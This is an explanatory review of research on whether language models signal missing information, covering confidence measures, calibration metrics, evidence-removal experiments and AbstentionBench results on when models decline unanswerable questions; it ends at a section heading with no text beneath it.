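# Whether language models signal missing information: confidence on unanswerable questions and beyond a knowledge cutoff

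## What would it mean for a model to signal that information is missing?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text, which contains nothing written after a certain date. This procedure produces a fluent reply whether or not the training text and the prompt contain the information needed for a correct answer.

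*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 20 datasets for testing when models decline to answer. It gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't stated. A model could ask for the weight, explain the calculation, or simply name a number of milligrams.

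A model signals missing information when its reply, or the computation behind it, changes because something needed is absent. For example, a model asked for a dose without the weight needed to calculate it might request the weight, state 30 percent confidence instead of the usual 90, or give ten different doses in ten attempts. The change in a signal matters more than its level, so a model that hedges on every reply gives no useful signal, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

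### Six kinds of missing information

| What is missing | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer at all | What was Julius Caesar's last thought? | Nothing anyone could supply |
| A true premise | Who is the present king of France? | A correction to the question |
| A clear meaning | Where does the new Fallout game take place? | The name of the game |
| A fact in the supplied text | How much prednisone, at 5 mg per kilogram, for this dog? | The dog's weight |
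| A fact newer than the training data | Who won last week's election? | A search, or a recent document |
| The current version of a fact that has changed | Which club does Lionel Messi play for? | A search, and a reason to distrust the old answer |

Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish an unknown answer from an incomplete context by asking whether further details would make the question answerable. They would not for the question about Caesar's last thought, but one number would be enough for the question about the dog. A single question can be of several kinds at once.

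False premises, meaning untrue assumptions built into a question, are common in ordinary use. In CREPE, a dataset of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter rest on one, according to Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*. So are unclear questions. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, cite an earlier finding that more than half of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used question-answering dataset, are underspecified. They separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer, and write the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* as a sum over the possible meanings *d*:

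$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

Suppose a model gives equal probability to two readings of the Fallout question and, under each reading, assigns probability 1 to a different place. Each place then gets a probability of 0.5, even though the model isn't missing any fact about either game. A reader who sees only the 0.5 can't tell whether to supply a fact or rephrase the question.

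The last two rows of the table concern time. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The effective cutoff can differ from the one the developer states, so researchers try to find it by experiment. In *EvoWiki*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024) sorted facts from the public database Wikidata by comparing versions from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024. They called a fact "stable" if it stayed the same throughout, "evolved" if it was established early and then changed, and "uncharted" if it first appeared after the cutoff.

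When a fact changes after a model's training cutoff, the model may still have the old answer. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) gives the example of Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. A model with an earlier cutoff can name Paris Saint-Germain, and nothing in its training data marks that answer as outdated. Tang and colleagues found signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Without documents to consult, it gave the current answer to 7 percent of simple questions about changed facts, and its score rose to 25 percent when outdated answers were also accepted. There is therefore less reason to expect low confidence on a changed fact than on an entirely new one.

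A post-cutoff question is about something that happened or changed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and it usually has a correct answer that people can look up. An unanswerable question either has no correct answer or can't be answered correctly by anyone from the information available. Kirichenko and colleagues still count post-cutoff questions among those a model should abstain from answering, because a model without a search tool is no better able to answer them than unanswerable ones.

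### The signals a model can give

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI developer Anthropic of models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its methods and later ones fall into two groups, depending on whether the model has already produced an answer.

Researchers have four common ways to measure a model's confidence in an answer it has given. The most direct is stated confidence, where they ask the model to state the probability that its answer is right. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the same model again after each answer and requires a number between 0 and 1 with no explanation.

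How a model is asked for its confidence has a large effect on its reply. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested three formats on five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One format asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and another asked for one of five verbal labels. The third let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for a pass. The number had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the label and −0.07 with the choice, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the same model chose to pass in 27 percent of those cases. Under that scoring, passing is the better choice only if the chance of being right is below two thirds, so the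 two replies contradict each other. The study covered only small models, but its results are a reason to check which prompt produced any stated confidence.

Token probability needs no extra request. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its *T* tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Longer answers get lower products, so researchers often take the *T*-th root. Kadavath and colleagues also note that a model may divide its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions of the same name, in which case a low probability for one version reflects the choice of wording.

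Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids part of this problem. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the same answer comes back. Cole and colleagues drew ten samples and measured the share that matched the model's most likely answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

P(True) is the model's estimate that a given answer is right. The prompt shows the question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The researcher then reads off the probabilities of the two options as the next token, without needing the model to write anything:

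$$\text{P(True)} = \frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False})}$$

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, made before answering, of the probability that it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, recorded the share that were correct, and trained an extra output on the model to predict that share from the question alone. For an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18 percent. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the figure rose to 78 percent, although the training had used only questions without accompanying text. Wagner and other researchers skip the training and ask the model whether it can answer correctly.

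A sufficiency judgement is the model's reply when asked whether the available evidence is enough. It can come before or after an answer. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, have the model choose between answering now and seeking more information, and use the probability of answering now as the score. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, first obtain an answer, then ask whether the information so far establishes it as the only correct one, and call the resulting probability P(SUFFICIENT).

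Abstention is the signal that an ordinary user sees. It means declining to give a definite answer, and it includes saying that information is missing. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in their research survey *Know Your Limits*, describe a spectrum from "I don't know" to partial abstention, where the model gives an answer after a disclaimer. What counts as abstention depends on the kind of gap. Under the grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a reply that points out a problem in the question counts. For questions whose answers change with time, the instructions in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) call for a statement that the model has no access to recent developments. Graders are usually language models, and they make mistakes. The one that Kirichenko and colleagues used was right on 88 percent of a hand-labelled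 sample. Small differences between abstention rates from different studies therefore mean little.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a reply) can also use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from those activations. A probe can show that a model's computation distinguishes two kinds of question even when its replies do not, but someone who sees only the text can't use one.

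### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether a model "knows what it doesn't know" may mean any of four things: whether a particular answer is right, whether the model can answer the question correctly, whether the question's premise is true, or whether there is enough evidence to answer it.

Kadavath and colleagues separated the first two. P(True) concerns whether an answer is correct by accepted standards, whoever wrote it, while P(IK) concerns whether a particular model can answer the question, which can differ between models. To see whether P(IK) captured this difference, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only it answered correctly and 0.41 on questions that only the second did. The second model averaged 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on the first's. The gaps are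 real but small, which suggests that P(IK) in these models mostly measured how hard a question is for any model.

"Know" also means only that a model answers correctly at a high rate here. Kadavath and colleagues give an example, which they credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans, where a model is asked to name a composite number (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four.

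Neither P(True) nor P(IK) can show on its own whether a question has a false premise. Any name offered as the present king of France should get a low P(True), and the question should get a low P(IK), but so should a question with a true premise about an obscure medieval bishop. The user needs a correction in the first case and a reference book in the second. Only a direct question about the premise tests for that difference, and models may or may not answer it well.

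An answer can be correct even when the evidence is insufficient to establish it. Zhang and colleagues built guessing games in which clues to a secret city arrive one at a time. In one game the city is Bogor, in Indonesia, and the clues so far are that it is in Asia, inland, tropical and in the southeast of the continent. A model that guesses Bogor at this point is right, so a high P(True) would be accurate, but a good judgement of sufficiency would be low because other cities still fit the clues. A model can also misread evidence that is sufficient and give a wrong answer.

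Studies also differ on what counts as "enough" evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, treats evidence as sufficient if it contains everything that human annotators marked as necessary. Li and colleagues instead have a model answer repeatedly from the same evidence and measure sufficiency as the share of correct answers, so the same documents can be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. Under their definition, judging sufficiency is very close to estimating P(IK) with the evidence in the prompt. If a model fills a gap in the documents from memory and rates the evidence as sufficient, that rating is overconfident by the annotators' standard but correct by Li and colleagues'. The annotators' standard is the relevant one for someone who needs an answer that the documents support, as in fact-checking.

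Wen and colleagues' formal account of abstention uses one function to score whether a query can be answered at all and another to score confidence in a particular response. The system abstains if either score is zero. A third function covers human values, such as safety. Wagner's findings in five open models also support separating answerability from confidence, since ordinary answer confidence tracked correctness much better than it tracked answerability.

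### How to score a signal

A signal is calibrated if confidence agrees with accuracy, so that answers given 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin:

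$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect, though the result depends on how the researcher draws the bins. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

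Lower is better, and a constant 50 percent earns 0.25.

AUROC is the probability that a signal ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the signal's values. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The two kinds can be right and wrong answers, or answerable and unanswerable questions, and a signal can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

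Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90 percent confidence in each answer. Seventy of the questions are answerable, and the model gets 63 of them, or 90 percent, right, so it is perfectly calibrated on those questions. The other 30 are unanswerable, so every definite answer to them counts as wrong. Accuracy on the full set is therefore 63 percent, 27 points below the model's confidence. Because every answer has the same confidence score, the scores distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

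An obvious fix is to lower every confidence to 63 percent. The table compares this with a model that keeps 90 percent confidence on the answerable questions and assigns zero confidence to its answers to the unanswerable ones.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC, answerable against unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent on all 100 | 0.27 | 0.306 | 0.5 |
| 63 percent on all 100 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.5 |
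| 90 percent on the 70 answerable, 0 on the 30 unanswerable | 0 | 0.063 | 1 |

The repair reduces the calibration error to zero, but it doesn't help identify the thirty bad questions, and it makes the model underconfident on the seventy good ones. The example assumes that the model always gives a definite answer. If it replied "nobody knows" to one of the thirty, 90 percent confidence in that reply could be appropriate, and a researcher who expected a low number would misread it.

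Ghosh and colleagues report real data with a pattern similar to the 63 percent model. They compared signals on 842 questions, of which their small models answered 28 percent correctly. Stated confidence, converted from verbal labels to probabilities, had an ECE of 0.033, about half the 0.068 for agreement among samples. But stated confidence stayed close to the overall success rate and separated right answers from wrong ones less well than agreement did. Its Brier score was also worse, at 0.171 against 0.147.

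The same weakness appears when the question stays fixed and the evidence changes. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time with the full documents and 10 percent of the time with a key paragraph removed. Confidence of 50 percent in both conditions is calibrated on average but does not signal that the paragraph is missing. Li and colleagues show that the squared error of a confidence score has two parts, one for each question's average and one for the changes within a question, and that calibration does not limit the second. In this example the first part is zero and the second is 0.16. They therefore also require confidence to rise or fall by the same amount as the model's chance of success when the evidence changes.

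## Does confidence fall when the needed evidence is taken away?

A direct way to test whether confidence reflects missing information is to keep the question the same and change only the information the model is given. In most of the experiments below, stated confidence fell when evidence was removed, but often by only a few points while accuracy fell by tens of points.

### When the right answer is missing

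*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The researchers then deleted the correct option from every question and added "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" at a random position, which made it the only right choice. Each model gave an answer and a confidence figure. For four of the models, the researchers also computed the token probability of the chosen letter as a share of the total for all four letters.

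The table shows percentages before and after the change. "Accuracy" after the change is the share of questions on which the model chose the new option, and the gap is stated confidence minus accuracy. Confident errors are the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly with stated confidence above 80 percent. The researchers call this the unsafe confident error rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap | Confident errors | Token probability, after only |
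|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4 → 38.2 | 90.9 → 86.3 | 12.5 → 48.1 | 18.0 → 42.8 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6 → 36.8 | 90.1 → 87.1 | 19.5 → 50.3 | 24.8 → 42.4 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5 | 82.8 → 19.2 | 80.9 → 69.1 | −1.9 → 49.9 | 3.4 → 18.6 | not available |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0 → 15.6 | 90.8 → 97.0 | 15.8 → 81.4 | 22.2 → 82.8 | 28.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8 → 23.8 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 48.9 → 76.0 | 49.8 → 76.0 | 65.7 |

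GPT-5 lowered its stated confidence the most, by 12 points, while its accuracy fell by 64 points. The two small open models, Llama and Mistral, became more confident. GPT-5, Llama and Mistral all chose the new option less than 25 percent of the time, which is the rate expected from picking letters at random.

GPT-5 reported confidence above 80 percent on only about 23 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 69 percent for GPT-4o. Someone who ignored every answer with confidence at or below 80 percent would avoid most of GPT-5's errors. But they would probably discard many right answers too, because GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was only 81 percent.

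Token probability wouldn't have helped with GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, since it was slightly higher than their stated confidence. Llama stated 97 percent confidence on average, but the probability of its chosen letter averaged 28 percent. The lowest possible value for the top choice among four is 25 percent, so this looks like guessing. But the published tables give no token probabilities for the original questions, so it's unclear whether removing the answer caused the low figure. Llama's other numbers also need caution, because its published rate of wrong answers (79.8 percent) is lower than its rate of confident errors (82.8 percent), which is impossible.

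A more basic problem with the design is that deleting an answer option leaves the symptoms and test results in place. The question still contains everything a doctor would need, so the natural response is "none of these" rather than "insufficient information". A model that worked out the right answer could reasonably treat the new option as false. The low rates in the table may partly reflect the option's wording.

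In a separate experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the questions intact and added warnings, the strongest of which said that the information "may be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis". Stated confidence fell by 1 to 4 points compared with no warning. Nothing was missing from these questions and accuracy hardly changed, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should not have fallen much, though the researchers count the small drop as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

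### When facts are missing from the text

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) uses 45 short fictional cases in which the choice is between probable Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems related to depression. The evidence ranges from strong support for one diagnosis, through an even balance, to strong support for the other. A third of the cases are clear, a third contain conflicting signs, and a third omit informative clinical evidence, such as a relative's account or a cognitive test. The study gave each case to its main model, gpt-4.1-nano (a small OpenAI model), in three prompt formats. Each time, the model gave a diagnosis, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a yes or no on whether it needed more information.

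Confidence averaged about 81 percent on the clear cases and 71 percent on those with missing information. Part of this difference arises because leaving out facts also weakens the evidence for the diagnosis. With the strength of the evidence and the prompt format held constant, missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points.

That drop is small, but a large one wasn't warranted because the omitted facts usually weren't essential. On cases with a definite diagnosis, the model's accuracy was 100 percent when the case was clear and 94 percent when information was missing. Nazzal also ran the cases on gpt-5.5, which got every definite diagnosis right, and its confidence still varied with the evidence and the type of case.

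Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, removed evidence that mattered more. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions with the full supporting text, about half of its sentences, none of it, or several kinds of misleading text. The table shows GPT-4o's stated confidence and accuracy, in percent, on two of their three datasets, based on 200 questions per dataset. SciQ contains science questions with a supporting passage. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, with a worked solution as the "evidence".

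| Text supplied to GPT-4o | SciQ: confidence | SciQ: accuracy | GSM8K: confidence | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | 98.6 | 91.5 | 99.1 | 97.0 |
| About half the sentences | 94.8 | 82.0 | 96.0 | 77.4 |
| None | 92.5 | 73.0 | 92.4 | 24.0 |
| Evidence for a different question | 86.1 | 70.0 | 89.0 | 19.5 |
| False statements in place of the evidence | 87.5 | 67.5 | 88.3 | 16.5 |

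Confidence fell each time evidence was removed. On the arithmetic problems, though, removing the worked solution lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 73 points and its confidence by only 7. On the third dataset, TriviaQA, GPT-4o could answer most questions without the evidence. Its accuracy fell from 96 percent with full evidence to 94 percent with none, and its confidence fell by about the same amount, from 93.3 to 91.5.

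### Would a five-point drop be a useful warning?

Someone who asks a model about one case sees only one confidence figure. They don't see the figure the model would have given with the full information, so they can't measure a drop. They can only compare the figure they have with a fixed threshold.

A confidence threshold might detect missing information in Nazzal's narrow task. Average confidence ranged from 64 to 78 percent for the groups of cases with missing information, and from 81 to 85 percent for clear cases with a definite diagnosis. A threshold of 80 percent would separate these averages, but it could only be chosen after seeing the results, and each average covers only nine trials. Changes in the prompt would also interfere with the threshold, since calling the two diagnoses by name instead of by letter lowered confidence by 3.2 points, two thirds of the effect of missing information.

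A fixed confidence threshold fails across different kinds of question. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 92.4 percent confidence on arithmetic without a worked solution and was right 24 percent of the time. On trivia with full evidence, it averaged 93.3 percent confidence and was right 96 percent of the time. Unless individual scores separated the two groups far better than the averages do, any threshold that caught most of the arithmetic answers would also flag many of the trivia answers. A drop of a few points could still help a developer who tests one task repeatedly and knows its usual score.

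The model's answers to Nazzal's yes-or-no question were a clearer warning than its confidence figure. They matched the intended answer in all 45 trials with missing information and in 84 percent of trials overall, with the worst results on conflicting cases. Nazzal cautions that a "yes" can express general caution, a view that more information would be nice to have, or a judgement that the case is undecidable.

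### When the evidence is wrong or off the subject

A document search can also return text that contradicts the truth or is about something else. Confidence was less reliable in these cases than when text was absent.

Conflicting signs did not reliably lower gpt-4.1-nano's confidence in Nazzal's cases. With the strength of the evidence held constant, the estimated drop was 0.1 points (p = 0.94). The model did worst on cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline and some signs of depression, getting 44 percent right with an average confidence of 73 percent. A doctor would most want a warning in cases like these, but the result rests on three cases, each in three prompt formats.

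Kim and colleagues found a more extreme example in GPT-3.5-turbo. On arithmetic problems with no worked solution, the model was right 8 percent of the time and stated 74 percent confidence. When the researchers supplied a false solution, its accuracy fell to 2 percent and its confidence rose to 93 percent. GPT-4o's confidence fell, as the table shows. On the science questions, both models were almost as confident and accurate with false sentences added to the true evidence as they were with the true evidence alone.

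Irrelevant text had a different effect. Kim and colleagues start from a rule of Bayesian reasoning, which says that evidence *E* with no bearing on a hypothesis *H* should leave its probability unchanged:

$$P(H \mid E) = P(H)$$

GPT-3.5-turbo broke this rule on the science questions. Its confidence fell from 85 percent with no text to 71 percent with a passage from another question. The researchers call this drop a departure from rational belief. But accuracy also fell, from 67 to 53 percent, so the lower confidence was justified. Passages from a different dataset lowered both confidence and accuracy less.

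Adding unhelpful text to a prompt doesn't always lower a model's confidence, however. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), researchers cut off a model's reasoning shortly before its end and asked how confident it was in the partial solution. On average, the model gave the same reasoning a higher confidence rating when the prompt contained additional context than when it contained only the problem.

### Does disagreement between repeated answers work better?

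Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, measured agreement among repeated answers instead of stated confidence. The approach borrows from multiple imputation, in which a statistician fills the gaps in a dataset several times with different plausible values, and the spread of the results shows how much the gaps matter. By analogy, a model's answers should vary more when more of the relevant text is missing.

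Van Buuren used 400 questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a short phrase from an accompanying paragraph. The model, gpt-4o-mini, saw the whole paragraph, the first 50, 30 or 10 percent of it, or nothing. It answered each question ten times in one to three words. Van Buuren then computed the share of answers that matched the most common one, which the paper calls confidence, and the entropy of the answers:

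$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of samples that gave answer *k*. Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree. Suppose five of the ten answers are "Paris". If the other five are all "Lyon", entropy is 0.69, and if they name five different cities, it is 1.50. The share for the most common answer is 50 percent in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

As the text got shorter, entropy rose along with the loss of accuracy, while agreement fell more slowly. Entropy also predicted accuracy slightly better than agreement did. With half of each paragraph shown, entropy explained 24 percent of the variation in accuracy between questions, and agreement explained 19 percent. With a tenth shown, the figures were 25 and 21 percent.

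In a subset of 148 questions that depended on the paragraph, accuracy without any text was 5 percent and agreement was 52 percent. The paper describes agreement as staying high while accuracy collapses, which understates the drop in agreement. It had fallen from 100 percent, since the subset included only questions that the model answered unanimously when it had the whole paragraph. This is a much bigger fall than stated confidence showed in the experiments above, but the comparison favors agreement because the rule for choosing the subset also required the answers to vary once the text was gone.

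On 41 of the 400 questions, the model answered correctly with the full paragraph but gave the same wrong answer every time, or nearly every time, without it. One question asked what AFC stands for. The paragraph was about American football, and the correct answer was "American Football Conference". Without the paragraph, the model consistently gave the name of an Asian football body. That is a sensible reading of an unclear question, but neither entropy nor agreement would reveal that the model had lost the information it needed. On another 54 questions, the model gave the same right answer with and without the paragraph, so low entropy was appropriate.

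Van Buuren also proposes a measure of how much a given text helps. It compares the entropy with the text, *H*, to the entropy without it, $H_0$, and counts any increase as zero:

$$\rho = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H)}{H_0}$$

The full paragraphs removed about 81 percent of the original entropy. Anyone who can query a model repeatedly can compute this figure without knowing the right answer, by comparing the model's answers with and without the text. The figure measures only how much more uniform the text made the answers, and a misleading text could do that too. The results also cover only one small model. Cutting a paragraph from the end removes the crucial sentence for some questions but not for others.

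### Stated confidence bunches at the top of the scale

Small drops in stated confidence are hard to interpret, partly because models use only a small part of the scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, examined stated confidence from 33 models on up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91 percent of the questions. The most extreme, Google's small Gemma 3 1B, gave 100 on 96 percent of them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar ceiling for models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but it takes the figure from Cacioli's work, so it isn't independent support.

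Cacioli borrows a screen from personality testing, where psychologists check whether a person ticked the same box throughout before they interpret the score. The screen splits confidence into high and low at a chosen cut-off, then counts the wrong answers given with high confidence and the right answers given with low confidence. A model fails if, for example, at least 95 percent of its errors have high confidence and there are enough errors to be sure of the pattern. It passes only if high confidence is measurably more common on right answers than on wrong ones.

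The result depends on the confidence cut-off. At 50, 24 of the 33 models fail because their confidence almost never falls that low. At cut-offs between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 of them pass. The full scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.70, so a fall from 95 to 90 can be informative, even though it would never trigger a rule that requires confidence below 50. A five-point change may cover much of the range that a model uses. All of the questions had correct answers, so the study doesn't show what happens when evidence is missing.

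Cacioli's current version corrects an earlier one from April 2026. The testing software had recorded 71 refusals by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as high-confidence answers, and the scoring had then marked them as errors. As a result, the earlier version reported that the model was more confident when it was wrong.

### High confidence in "I don't know"

The same confusion can arise whenever a test offers an option to decline. *PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 open models 16,637 multiple-choice questions based on facts from Wikidata. Every question included the options "I don't know" and "No correct option". One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got 6.6 percent right, below the 8.6 percent expected from guessing. The average token probability of the letter it chose was 97.9 percent.

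The resulting overconfidence of 91 points is misleading, because the model chose "I don't know" on most of the questions and the 97.9 percent mostly measures its confidence in that option, not in a false answer. Its replies were still a poor sign that the right answer was missing, since it chose "I don't know" so often whether or not the options included one.

Chetvergov and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in Mistral's Ministral-3-14B. Its accuracy was 52.4 percent and its average token probability was 54.7 percent, the closest match among the 18 models. Despite this good calibration on questions with a right answer, it picked a false answer 96 percent of the time on 1,849 further questions from which the researchers had removed the right one. The published confidence figures cover only the questions with a right answer, so they don't show whether its token probability fell on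 the others.

The averages in the MedMCQA table have this problem too, because they mix confidence in a diagnosis with confidence in the choice of "insufficient information". High confidence is correct only in the second case. GPT-5's expected calibration error after the change was 60 points, larger than its overall gap of 50 points between confidence and accuracy, which can happen only if accuracy exceeded confidence in some of the bins. Since "insufficient information" was the only accurate choice, GPT-5 must have given fairly low confidence to some of those choices. It may have been rating its confidence in a diagnosis instead.

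Counting only the wrong answers avoids the ambiguity. If the researchers used the same 80 percent threshold before and after the change, the share of GPT-4o's errors that were confident fell from 83 to 69 percent, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 84 to 67. GPT-5's rose slightly, from 20 to 23 percent, and nearly all of Mistral's errors were confident both times. Confident errors therefore increased mostly because the models made more errors, and confidence in wrong answers fell noticeably only for the two GPT-4o models.

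## Do models decline questions that cannot be answered?

Most chatbot users see no confidence figure, only whether the model answers or declines. In 2023 researchers built two sets of questions to test whether models decline when they should. SelfAware mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, and UnknownBench includes questions about things that don't exist. Developers have since replaced the models in those studies. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, covers many more kinds of question. Its main finding is that models tend to decline when nobody knows the answer, but often answer when a necessary detail is missing.

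### How AbstentionBench works

The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues listed 82 existing datasets, kept 17 and made three more. The sources range from search queries and medical cases to moral dilemmas. For the three new datasets, the researchers took maths and science problems that give some background before the final question. They kept one copy of each problem intact and deleted all the background from another, which might leave only the question of how many apples are left, with no mention of how many there were.

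They sort the questions into six kinds, which can overlap. Five correspond roughly to gaps described earlier: unknown answers, false premises, unclear intentions, missing context and outdated answers. The sixth is subjective questions, where the answer depends on a person's views or experience. It is debatable whether some of these should count as unanswerable, since a reader may want a model to take a position on a moral dilemma.

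The 20 models include OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, open models with 7 to 405 billion parameters, and several versions of open models from successive stages of training. All date from mid-2025 or earlier.

A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, is given each question and reply and classifies the reply as an abstention or not. The definition of abstention is broad and includes replies that say "I don't know", add a caveat, point out what can't be answered or answer only part of the question. Apart from grading errors, a low score therefore means that a model often gave a definite answer with no caveat.

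The main score is recall, which measures how often a model abstained when it should have. A model that abstained on every question would have perfect recall, so the researchers also measure precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, and the models' usual mistake was answering when they should have abstained.

### Which questions did models decline?

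Recall was close to perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Models struggled with all five other kinds of question. One likely reason is that a reader can tell from the wording that a question about Julius Caesar's last thought is unanswerable, while a question about a dose looks like an answerable one until the reader begins the calculation and notices that the weight is missing.

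Model size had almost no effect on average recall in the Llama family, from 8 to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest averages, but no model led on every dataset. The reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises, but not in general.

More accurate models tended to decline more often on the maths problems without their background, but they declined less often on questions whose answers had changed since the models' knowledge cutoffs. Abstention therefore doesn't seem to be one general skill that improves as models do.

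### Reasoning training made models answer more often

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from, pairing DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average, even though the working gives a model a chance to notice missing information. Abstention also fell in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on, although s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on answerable problems in those subjects.

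The researchers also varied how much s1.1 could reason, cutting it off at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and then requiring an answer. With more reasoning, accuracy rose, while abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. R1 Distill showed the same trend. OpenAI's o1, which has a setting for reasoning effort, gave mixed results. The evidence that reasoning hurts abstention therefore comes mainly from two open models from early 2025, and it may not apply to later models with different training.

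Another comparison tracks abstention across the training stages of Tülu 3, a series of open models whose makers published a version after each stage. The first two stages, imitation of good replies and then training on people's preferences, raised abstention on most kinds of question. But abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during the first stage. Abstention fell again in the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the early drop may come from a shortage of training examples with missing context.

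The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. When the grader also read the reasoning, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but counting these as abstentions lowered precision. Because s1.1 was trained to write "Wait" and question its own steps, its reasoning also contains doubts about problems it can solve.

### What a system prompt changed

Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) describing when a model should not give a definite answer. The prompt increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision.

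They doubt that this fixes the underlying problem, which they describe as an inability to reason about uncertainty. The result is partly evidence against that description. If the models couldn't distinguish the two kinds of question at all, a prompt encouraging them to abstain would have made them decline answerable questions too, and precision would have fallen. Some failures seem instead to come from a tendency to answer, which an instruction can weaken. But the prompt did not remove all the failures, and a developer has to describe the relevant situations in advance.

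### Reasoning models that find the gap and don't decline

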